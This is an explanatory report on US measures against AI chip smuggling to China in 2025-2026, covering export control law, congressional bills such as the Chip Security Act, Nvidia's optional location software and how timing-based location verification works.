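# US demands for measures against AI chip smuggling: Congress, the White House and the chip sellers, 2025 to 2026

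## What the United States restricts, and how AI chips are diverted

AI chip smuggling means moving powerful processors used for artificial intelligence to China and other restricted countries without the licence that US law requires. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. The best known come from Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD. The United States has barred unlicensed sales of the strongest chips to China since October 2022, but some have reached China through middlemen in third countries. Since 2025, members of both parties in Congress, and at times the White House, have demanded measures to stop this, chiefly a way to locate exported chips.

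### The law and the agency

Export controls are the US rules on which goods may go to which countries and buyers, and on when the sender needs a licence. The controls on chips rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy bill. The Act, codified in the United States Code as *Export Control Reform* (2019), deals with "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It directs the president to control their export from the United States, their reexport from one foreign country to another, and their in-country transfer, whether by Americans or foreigners. An in-country transfer changes an item's use or user within a single foreign country, so a sale between two firms in the same city can count.

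The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations, decides on licence applications and keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled product a classification number. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the reason for control and on the destination, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

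US jurisdiction also covers some products made abroad, which matters because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. A foreign-made item falls under the Act if it contains more than a minimal share of US content. Another rule, which BIS extended to advanced computing in October 2022, covers goods that foreign plants make with US technology, software or equipment.

Both chip sellers and advocates of tracking can find support in the Act's statement of policy. Sellers can cite the passage that allows controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and warns that controls tend to be less effective when the United States applies them alone to goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere. Advocates of tracking can cite its call for strong monitoring and "the ability to swiftly interdict unapproved transfers".

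### Which chips, and for whom

The October 2022 rule created two numbers that recur in later disputes, 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. But a server could fall under an older number on the list, and the rule then covered it only through a general phrase about any other listed item of equal performance. BIS revised the rule in October 2023. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the new rule replaced the old performance criteria of 3A090 with simpler paragraphs .a and .b, and added a ".z" paragraph under nine other numbers, so that a powerful chip or server has an explicit entry wherever it sits on the list. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, the main bill of the following years, uses these numbers to define its scope, with 3A090 and 3A001.z for chips and 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers.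 Products under these numbers are the "covered chips" of the debate.

By the end of 2024, either the destination or the buyer could make a US export licence necessary for AI chips. Exporters needed a licence to ship to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 of the export regulations, unless that country also belonged to one of two groups of favoured partners. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also applied the chip controls to Macau since January 2023. A 2024 BIS text also required a licence for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever it operated, such as a Chinese cloud provider with a data centre abroad. A server going to a country outside those groups, for a buyer with no such headquarters or parent, could generally be exported without a licence. The United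 States has since changed these rules, but much of the smuggling problem grew out of them.

BIS reviewed licence applications to export the strongest chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers describe as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service. But BIS made clear in October 2023 that it could still consider and approve individual cases. Under the *Regional stability* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the presumption also applies to firms outside China whose ultimate parent is Chinese.

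BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms and people whose activities it judges contrary to US security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them even with many goods that others can buy freely. A list of names is easy to get around, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) shows with the telecoms firm Huawei. In November 2020 Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor phone business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with US suppliers.

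### The route of one chip

In a lawful order, Nvidia sells a processor to a server maker, which mounts it with others in a machine. The product's export classification number then changes from one for chips to one for computers. At this point Nvidia knows its customer and may know the project the machines are for.

The server maker then sells the machine to a distributor in a South-East Asian country outside the restricted groups. If the machine ships from a plant in Taiwan, US law treats the shipment as a reexport, even though the machine never enters the United States. Because the buyer has no Chinese parent, the shipment needs no licence, and BIS receives no application naming the final user. The distributor resells the machine to a data centre or to a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips by the hour or under contract. The neocloud installs it and sells computing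 time to a customer who logs in remotely and may be anywhere.

Nvidia and the server makers have contracts with the distributors they sell to, but after that sale they rely on what the next party reports. An order form may name a data centre as the destination, but it cannot show that the machine arrived or stayed there. A dishonest distributor can send the machines to China, or a dishonest data centre can take delivery, let an inspector count the racks, and then ship them out. BIS can send officials to check (the Act calls these visits post-shipment verifications), but a visit only confirms where a machine is on that day. There are only estimates of how many chips have been diverted in these ways.

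A neocloud operator knows who rents its machines, but the companies that made and sold the hardware generally do not unless the operator tells them.

### Smuggling, breach, weaker chips and rented chips

Much of the public argument about Chinese use of American chips runs together four things that the law treats separately.

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to an unauthorised place or user, and smuggling is deliberate diversion. A distributor who reroutes crates of chips to China, usually with false papers, is smuggling. The Act prohibits making misleading statements in export documents and taking part in a transaction with intent to evade the rules, so a single smuggled shipment can involve several offences.

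BIS may attach conditions to a licence, and a holder that breaks them violates the Act even if it falsifies no papers and the chips never leave the approved country. For example, if a licence names one data centre operator and the chips pass to another operator in the same country, that is an unauthorised in-country transfer. In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme to data centres around the world. The programme lets pre-approved sites receive goods under a general authorisation instead of separate licences, so enforcement focuses less on individual shipments and more on what the site does after approval.

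Selling a weaker chip that falls below the export-control thresholds, by contrast, is lawful. After the October 2022 rule restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100, the company made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips (400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100). The October 2023 rule restricted those too, and Nvidia then made the H20, a cut-down H100 suited to running trained AI models. The Congressional Research Service describes such designs as workarounds that fall just below the thresholds. Whether BIS should have set the thresholds lower is a separate policy question.

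Whether a chip was smuggled depends partly on when it reached China. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for a language model, and Chinese buyers could lawfully obtain that chip until the 2023 rule took effect. Chinese firms also had time to stockpile, since BIS takes months to prepare a rule and sometimes allows sales for a period after issuing it. A banned chip in a Chinese data centre is therefore only grounds for suspicion until someone establishes when it arrived.

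Remote access is the use of chips over a network by someone in another country. The Act defines an export as the shipment or transmission of an item, and an item as a commodity, software or technology. A Chinese company that rents time on a server in a third country receives none of these merely by renting, because the server stays where it is. The same company would need a licence to buy that server for its own data centre there, because it is headquartered in China. Tracking a chip's location does not prevent remote access, since the chip remains at its declared location. Commerce issued a rule in January 2025 to restrict Chinese access to computing through third parties, including cloud services, but rescinded it a few months later. In August 2025 the Congressional Research Service therefore still counted computing from third parties among the parts of the supply chain open to China. Commerce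 issued a new rule on rented chips in November 2026.

### When a seller is liable

A company that ships a covered chip to China without a licence violates the Act whatever it believed about the shipment, because the civil penalty clause does not specify a state of mind. For each violation, Commerce may impose a fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It may also revoke the company's licences or bar it from exporting controlled goods, which could harm a firm that sells worldwide more than the fine. A violation is a crime only if the person acted wilfully, which in American law generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The criminal penalty is a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

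The law is harder to apply when a seller makes a lawful sale and the customer then diverts the goods. The Act forbids anyone to sell, transport, finance or service an item "with knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, so the seller's liability depends on what counts as knowledge.

Under the regulations, knowledge of a circumstance includes certainty and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", in the wording that the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted in the Federal Register. An investigator may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts". The NYU Compliance & Enforcement blog dates the standard to 1996 and notes that American anti-bribery law uses the same idea. The definition is broad because a seller could otherwise protect itself by refusing to ask questions.

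Suppose a distributor orders two hundred servers for a company founded last month, at an address without the power supply to run them, and asks that nobody contact the customer. A sales manager who sees all this and decides not to ask questions is at serious legal risk under this definition. The risk is much lower for a manager who received plausible documents and had no reason for doubt, even if the servers end up in Shenzhen. BIS publishes guidance on "red flags" that call for questions, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that the knowledge standard still limits firms' responsibility for the end use of their products.

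Export Law Blog observed that neither the definition of knowledge nor the rule on violations specifies when a company, as distinct from an employee, knows something. It was writing about a case in which BIS charged the firm Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge. At a large seller, a salesman may suspect diversion and an engineer may see odd service requests, while the compliance officer has heard from neither.

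A firm that has made statements to Commerce about a licence has a heavier duty. It must report a material change as soon as it receives information that would alert "a reasonably prudent person". Many sales to third countries involved no licence, so the sellers made no such statements. The location tracking now being demanded would change what sellers are answerable for as well as what the government can find out, because a seller that receives a signal placing a server in the wrong country can hardly claim afterwards that it did not know.

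### What Congress and the executive can do

The Act gives most of the initiative to the executive. It exempts BIS's work from the law that ordinarily requires agencies to consult the public before issuing rules and lets courts review those rules. Commerce can subpoena witnesses, inspect company records, seize goods and investigate abroad as far as applicable law allows.

Congress kept some oversight of export controls. The president must give one committee in each chamber advance notice of changes to the regulations, with reasons, and Commerce must report on its controls every year. Commerce must also hand over licence files when the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee requests them, so the minority party can obtain them too.

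| Tool | What it can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Congress** | | |
| Bills | Change the Act or order BIS to write a rule | Need both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber against a veto |
| NDAA | Carries other measures along with defence policy, as it did the 2018 Act | Negotiators for the two chambers can drop a provision from the final text |
| Letters | Put questions to officials and companies on record; can call up licence files | Companies need not answer, and a committee may not freely publish confidential files |
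| Hearings | Make officials and executives answer in public | An invited witness can decline, and an answer changes no rule |
| Subpoenas | Compel testimony and documents | The majority usually controls them, and enforcement against a defiant witness is slow |
| **Executive** | | |
| Rules | Change the controlled products, destinations and conditions quickly | A later administration can reverse them as quickly |
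| Licences | Allow or refuse a sale, attach conditions, suspend or revoke permission | Reach only sales that need one; BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China |
| Guidance | Explains which warning signs sellers must look into | Leaves the knowledge standard as it is |
| Prosecutions | Punish smugglers and deter others | Prosecutors must prove wilfulness, often against people abroad |
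| Policy plans | Set priorities for the agencies | Bind no seller until an agency acts on them |

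## Spring to autumn 2025: the first demands that exported chips can be located

### The DeepSeek report

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on China, which can investigate but cannot send bills to the House floor, published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The report examined the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable chatbot had set off a fall in American technology shares that January. Most of it dealt with users' data, censorship and the copying of American models. In its last finding, the committee wrote that DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered by" Nvidia processors and "reportedly" used tens of thousands that the United States by then restricted from export to China.

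The number came from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, which estimated that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H100 and H800. The committee's footnotes on this point lead to that estimate, press reports and Nvidia's financial filings. The committee cited no purchase records.

The word "currently" matters because three of the four models had once been on lawful sale in China: the H800, the A100 (until October 2022) and the H20, which Washington restricted only in the week the committee published. Only the H100 was never sold there lawfully, so even if SemiAnalysis was right about every chip, its figures pointed directly to smuggling for about a sixth of them. The rest might have arrived legally.

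The committee's other argument concerned Singapore. In January 2022 China accounted for 25% of Nvidia's sales and Singapore for less than 5%. After the US imposed controls, Singapore's share overtook China's, yet shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue. The committee asked whether Chinese customers were buying through Singapore and diverting the goods. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*, Nvidia answered that its Singapore revenue reflects the billing address, often that of a US customer's subsidiary, and that the products go elsewhere, "including the United States and Taiwan, not to China". That explains the gap between billing and shipments, but it covers only the products' first destination, and server makers in Taiwan build machines for resale.

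The committee also overstated a criminal case. It wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek that violated US controls. The charge was fraud, and the link to DeepSeek came from Singapore's media, according to a Reuters report that NDTV published as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

The report came with a letter to Nvidia from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois. They asked about customers from 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and gave the company until 30 April to respond (Claims Journal, 2025). Nvidia said it followed the government's directions "to the letter". DeepSeek did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

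In June, an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to evade the controls. The official declined to say whether the attempt had worked. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek did have H100s bought after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that a rival's chief executive had claimed. Reuters could not verify how many DeepSeek had. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100".

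There is some technical support for Nvidia's account. *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites industry analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of DeepSeek's engineering improvements support its claim to have used H800s. But DeepSeek's own statements cannot settle the question, because admitting to using H100s would have meant admitting it had broken US law, as the analyst Gregory Allen pointed out in congressional testimony. In September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, in a document published alongside an article in *Nature* and reported in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. It still said it had trained the model on H800s.

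None of this proves that DeepSeek trained its famous model on smuggled chips. There is better evidence that it held some H100s, though it comes from unnamed people. The House Select Committee on China obtained documents from Nvidia and wrote to the Commerce Department in January 2026, complaining instead that Nvidia's technical support had let DeepSeek improve its model dramatically.

The April recommendations had more lasting influence than the chip count. The committee wanted more money for BIS, rewards for reporting violations, controls on remote access and a duty on chipmakers to track end users. It also proposed that BIS make on-chip location verification a condition of export licences for chips restricted from countries with a high risk of diversion. That condition would have missed much of the trade, because many sales to third countries needed no licence.

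### Warning signs for sellers

The AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have extended licensing to most of the world. It was due to take effect in mid-May, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explains that controls went back to where they had stood in December 2024. Sellers received guidance in place of the rule.

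The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) opens with eleven "red flags", which BIS drew up in response to diversion schemes it had identified. Some suggest a front company, such as a residential address with an order too big for personal use, little online presence, or an office shared with a firm on a US blacklist. Others arise when the seller cannot learn where the machines will be installed or where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, or when the data centre cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run them. Another is a cloud provider that will not affirm that none of its users are headquartered in China.

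Two of the flags are so broad that they are much less useful. One applies to any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, and the other to customers that did receive them and have since bought significantly more. Because the market is growing so fast, the two together cover most serious buyers, and compliance officers would stop nearly every order if they acted on each flag.

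BIS suggested that sellers check when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it, obtain a certificate naming the end user, and ask the data centre to confirm in writing that the end user may operate there. It also recommended visiting the site or using independent auditors. It advised extra scrutiny of data centres with 10 megawatts or more of power, enough to run several thousand high-end chips, because they could train AI models for Chinese companies.

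The guidance has legal weight, although BIS did not issue it as a regulation. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argues that such documents give exporters "knowledge", which can make a licence necessary for a sale that would otherwise not need one. BIS warned that sellers may not "self-blind".

But nearly all of these checks take place before the goods leave, and the procedure won't alert the seller if a distributor ships the machines elsewhere three months later. Members of Congress wanted to fix this.

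### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate on 8 May as S. 1705. The House version, H.R. 3447, followed a week later, sponsored by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, with three other Republicans (Moolenaar, Rick Crawford and Darin LaHood) and four Democrats (Bill Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer). The texts match almost word for word, except that the Senate version has Commerce coordinate its studies with the Secretary of Defense.

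The central clause would have given Commerce 180 days from enactment to require that every covered chip carry "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export, reexport or in-country transfer. It made no exception for allies and prescribed no particular technology. A mechanism could be software, firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), hardware or something physical, and the techniques only had to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law took effect. The drafters evidently meant the industry to use existing technology, since six months is far too short to redesign a chip.

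Anyone holding a licence or other authorisation for covered chips would also have had to report promptly to BIS on obtaining "credible information" that a product was somewhere other than the place stated in the application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. Tampering included attempts to disable or fool the location check. Because the clause refers to licence holders and their applications, it probably would not have applied to a distributor who had bought servers licence-free in South-East Asia, though the location requirement would have covered the servers themselves.

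Commerce would then have had a year to study whether to add further mechanisms. The subjects included ways to prevent tampering, "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip is computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, meaning whether a smuggled chip could be slowed or switched off. Officials would have had to weigh the cost, the effect on performance and the risk of creating new vulnerabilities, and to estimate what an adversary would have to spend to defeat each method at scale. If Commerce judged any mechanism appropriate, it would have had to make it compulsory within two years of finishing the study, giving priority to confidentiality.

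The bill also allowed, but did not require, Commerce to verify the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a register of each chip's location and current user, and demand the information it needed from licence holders.

In return, the sponsors offered the prospect of looser controls. Their preamble said the mechanisms might allow "increased flexibility" and let more partner countries receive larger shipments with less paperwork. But the operative text would have bound Nvidia to the new requirements without guaranteeing looser controls. It only required Commerce to send Congress yearly reports, starting two years after enactment, with any recommendations for relaxing controls on chips that met the requirements.

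### The White House: a plan to explore, and a doubter

The administration was divided. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told a conference in Washington in June 2025 that people talked about these chips as if a smuggler could carry them in a briefcase, but that they sit in server racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons. He said sending someone to count them was an easy way to check that they were where they should be. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion.

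Sacks was right that the equipment is bulky, but not every covered product is a two-ton rack. Smaller servers with eight GPUs ship in crates, like other computer equipment, and a count shows only what was there on the day of the visit. Some lawmakers drew the opposite conclusion from the equipment's size. In the *Letter to Committee Chairs Convene Nvidia Chip Diversion Hearing*, they argued that it made Nvidia's denials "difficult to reconcile with the scale of the smuggling", and asked what the company had known and when. Neither argument establishes how many chips had been diverted, which was the point in dispute.

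On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, most of which was about building data centres and selling American AI abroad. In it, the White House also called on Commerce, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy to work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute". The purpose, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025), was to ensure that the chips were not in "countries of concern". TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reported that two legislators who had introduced bills on location verification welcomed the recommendation.

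The White House now shared the sponsors' aim but had not yet agreed on how to achieve it. The word "explore" in the plan set no deadline and imposed no requirement on chip sellers. Michael Kratsios, who directed the science and technology office, expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. In August he confirmed in an interview that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips that would improve location tracking. He said he had not personally discussed the matter with Nvidia or AMD.

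Meanwhile the administration was loosening the controls themselves. In mid-July it told Nvidia it could resume H20 sales to China, reversing its April restriction. Moolenaar objected within days. *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (House Select Committee on China, 2025) cited the committee's April report as showing that H20s had been "instrumental" to DeepSeek's model. That was a firmer claim than the report had made, since it had only listed the H20 among the chips that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had.

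### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip and submit documents. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts as saying that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence of a back door (a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device), and Nvidia denied that its chips contained one.

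Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors instead of the H20, so it is hard to tell how far the regulator believed its own warning. Either way, Nvidia now faced a foreign government that was citing a bill Congress had not passed as grounds for suspecting a chip the company was about to sell again.

Nvidia responded more fully on 5 August in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." A kill switch is a built-in way to disable a device remotely. Reber argued that any such control would be a permanent flaw that criminals and hostile states could find and exploit. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the authorities. The US government promoted it in the 1990s, and researchers found weaknesses in it. He also rejected the comparison with software that finds or wipes a lost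 phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use it.

This is a strong argument against kill switches, since a hospital or bank that runs its systems on Nvidia chips would have good reason to fear a command that turns them off, whoever was supposed to control it. But location verification needs no such command. In the simplest design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near. The chip keeps working as before. A human audit gives similar information without adding any code.

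Nvidia's concern nonetheless had some basis, because the May bills ordered a study of ways to alter illicitly acquired chips, which could have led to a requirement. Huizenga's side had begun to address this before Reber wrote. A draft substitute dated 15 July, posted by the U.S. House of Representatives, removes the study and adds a clause stating that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, "geofencing" (which would stop a chip working outside a set area) or location checks built into hardware. The clause does not forbid Commerce from imposing these measures.

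Two of Nvidia's concerns, security and customer trust, still apply despite this distinction. Software that answers an outside server and guards a secret key gives attackers another target, and the added risk depends on how well Nvidia builds it. A customer in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur cannot easily confirm that a reporting function does only what the seller claims, and may not want its machines in an American register at all. A competitor in China would have reason to point this out to buyers.

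A location check that cannot disable a chip can only show that it is missing. If a server in Malaysia stops responding, its operator may have unplugged it for repairs or shipped it elsewhere, and it could be in Shenzhen by the time BIS finds out which. BIS could then refuse the operator further chips, but it could not recover the lost ones or stop them working. This difficulty for the sponsors may explain some of the suspicion, because anyone who wants to do more will eventually ask for a kill switch.

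### The attempt to use the defence bill

A standalone bill may wait a long time for a vote, so the backers looked for a larger bill to attach their proposal to. On 29 August Huizenga's office had an amendment ready for the House version of the NDAA for fiscal 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) follows the July draft closely but differs considerably from the May bill.

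| | Bills introduced in May 2025 | Amendment of 29 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for location verification | 180 days | One year |
| What counts as a mechanism | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical safeguard | The same, with examples: on-site audits, certified counts by US-based operators that control the chips, timed replies to a trusted server |
| Chips affected | All under the listed numbers | Only those marketed for AI data centres |
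| Further study | One year; includes checking workloads and altering illicitly acquired chips | Two years, with public consultation; neither subject listed |
| Kill switches and geofencing | No clause | Commerce need not require them |
| Foreign rivals | No clause | Yearly assessment of foreign chips; Commerce may extend US rules to them or, if that fails, waive the requirements |

Most of the changes favour the industry. The requirements no longer cover companies that only manufacture chips for others, as Nvidia's Taiwanese supplier does. Sellers that adopt improved mechanisms would get faster licensing, although another paragraph still requires Commerce to impose any improvement it identifies on everyone. By accepting audits, Huizenga also allowed roughly the method Sacks preferred, which was to send someone to count the chips.

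The amendment was unfinished. It had a bracketed question beside the register clause about what record companies were supposed to maintain, and question marks in place of a deadline for the first assessment of foreign chips. It also gave Commerce two years to do its study but required a report on the results within one year.

Congress left the Chip Security Act out of the final NDAA for fiscal 2026, which it passed in December 2025 and Trump signed on 18 December. The bills introduced in May were still pending in both chambers, and their sponsors had to start the following year with a new text.

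## December 2025: Nvidia's optional software for locating chips

While the Chip Security Act awaited a vote, Nvidia had built software that could estimate where its chips were. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported this on 9 December 2025, citing people familiar with the matter. Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately in the preceding months but had not released it.

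Nvidia confirmed the report the next day. Customers would choose whether to install the software, according to *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, the updated Reuters story as published by Deccan Chronicle. The software would use the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data while a processor works on it and let the processor prove its identity. It would estimate a chip's location from the delay in messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said its estimates would be about as accurate as those of other internet services, and Reuters wrote that the software could indicate which country a chip was in.

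Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on Blackwell, its newest chip generation at the time. Blackwell chips have more security features for attestation, in which a chip proves its identity by signing a message with a built-in key. The company was also examining options for the older Hopper and Ampere generations, which include the H100 and the A100 respectively.

Reuters wrote that the software, if Nvidia released it, could address calls from the White House and lawmakers of both parties for measures against smuggling. Those calls had grown louder as prosecutors charged smuggling rings with trying to bring more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* also cited press reports alleging that DeepSeek had trained models on smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no verified evidence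 of Blackwell smuggling.

In a blog post, Nvidia presented the software differently, as a service to help data centre operators track power use, find overheating and spot failing parts. The post did not mention smuggling, export controls or estimating location from delays. Nvidia stressed that customers would install the program themselves, that outsiders could inspect the code, and that the program could read data from a chip but not change its settings. Nvidia had a commercial reason to be careful, since China's internet regulator had questioned it in July about alleged tracking functions.

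Both descriptions could be accurate. A company with thousands of GPUs in several countries wants to know where they are as well as which ones are overheating. But a tool for controlling smuggling, unlike an operator's dashboard, has to report to someone other than the operator, even when the operator doesn't want it to.

In October 2021, a year before the first US controls on AI chips, Nvidia had already applied for a patent on proving where a device is. The patent document, *Remote attestation of device location* (Ramakrishnan, 2024), describes a device that combines a positioning circuit with a cryptographic processor. The 2025 software relies on timing, so it needs no positioning circuit.

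### How a delay limits a chip's distance

Nvidia described its timing method only in outline, but researchers have worked out the general technique in detail. Many later proposals build on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an April 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It compares timing with satellite positioning, which is far more precise, but an owner can fake satellite signals with cheap equipment, and the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre.

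In a timing check, a server at a known location, which researchers call a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new, nobody can have recorded the right answer in advance. Without the signature, any computer near the server could answer in the chip's place. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus likewise says that the network connection has to be authenticated.

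Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). The measured time covers the journey in both directions, so the server halves it:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

A round trip of 2 ms therefore means the chip is within 200 km of the server. It may be much closer, because signing the message, waiting in network equipment and following indirect cable routes all take some of that time. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

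Suppose a distributor says that a chip is in Singapore, but it is really in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. A chip in Singapore could answer a local server in a millisecond or two. A signal from that server to Shanghai and back has to travel 7,600 km, which takes 38 ms in fibre, however fast the chip is.

The owner can slow the chip's reply, but that only increases the chip's possible distance from the server. Adding 40 ms raises the round trip from 38 ms to 78 ms and the maximum distance from 3,800 km to 7,800 km. A chip that really is in Singapore would also come under suspicion if its owner added 40 ms, because the limit would grow from 200 km to 4,200 km, which is far enough to include Shanghai. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time one-sided evidence because a fast reply shows that a chip is near the server, while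 a slow one shows very little.

IAPS therefore recommended that regulators set a time limit for each server and treat the location of any chip that misses it as unconfirmed. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggested that a very wide area of possible locations could also be a warning sign, since it may mean that someone has tampered with the timing.

The limit of 200 km per millisecond applies to glass fibre, and radio or laser links can carry signals faster. To allow for any technology, a regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The minimum delay for the chip in Shanghai would then fall to about 25 ms, still far too long for a chip declared to be in Singapore. But the stricter rule would also widen the circle of possible locations around every correctly declared chip by half. IAPS tried it on real network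 delays and thought that perhaps more than half of the chips that were close enough would fail the test.

### Accuracy, servers and cost

IAPS illustrated the method with published internet delays and a hypothetical server in Osaka. A message from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 ms one way, so a chip there had to be within 933 km of Osaka, and no part of China is that close. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which gives a maximum distance of 4,848 km, more than three times the true distance. That is a poor estimate of the chip's location, but the method still worked as a test of whether a chip could be in China, because the Tokyo chip passed and the Shanghai chip did not.

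Internet delays can be a misleading measure of distance in individual cases. IAPS found that a message took about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai but 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. Routes depend on agreements between network companies as much as on geography. To reduce such errors, an unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that the servers time messages to each other to learn how delays relate to distance in their region. Each server would contact a chip about 20 times and keep the shortest result, since congestion can only add time. Officials would flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

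Alpay and Alpay tested timing on rented machines in 2026. In their first attempt, a machine in Sofia contacted reference points, but only 30 answered. The narrowest circle that had to contain the machine had a radius of 3,168 km. They could reject Sydney, Tokyo and New York as locations, but not Reykjavik. They then had devices in a large public measurement network contact the machines. With 168 devices, they placed a machine with a B200, a Blackwell chip, within 44 km of the data centre where its provider said it was. The nearest device received an answer in 0.79 ms, so the machine had to be within 79 km of it. They placed a machine with an older V100, which had no device that close, within 270 km of its declared site.

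These results show that timing can locate a machine more precisely than to a country if there are enough devices nearby. However, the tests covered very few machines, and nobody was trying to deceive the researchers. The landmarks also need checking. One of the original 169 devices gave an answer that was physically impossible for its registered position, so the researchers discarded it.

Estimates of how many servers a worldwide system needs differ depending on the task. The design note cites research that came within about 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. AI Frontiers reported that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. IAPS thought that several dozen at most would be enough just to show that chips are outside restricted countries. Its plan put a few servers on each continent far from China and Russia, and one for each big city or subregion in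 East Asia and parts of South-East Asia and Eastern Europe.

Malaysia is one of the easier cases. Singapore is about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur but nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest part of China likely to have a large data centre. A chip in Kuala Lumpur would therefore pass if it responded to a server in Singapore in less than about 20 ms. The round trip takes at least 3 ms, which leaves plenty of room for network delays. Taiwan is much harder because the strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and a signal can cross it and return in 1.3 ms. Ordinary network delays are often longer than that, so a chip in Taiwan may need a server in its own city.

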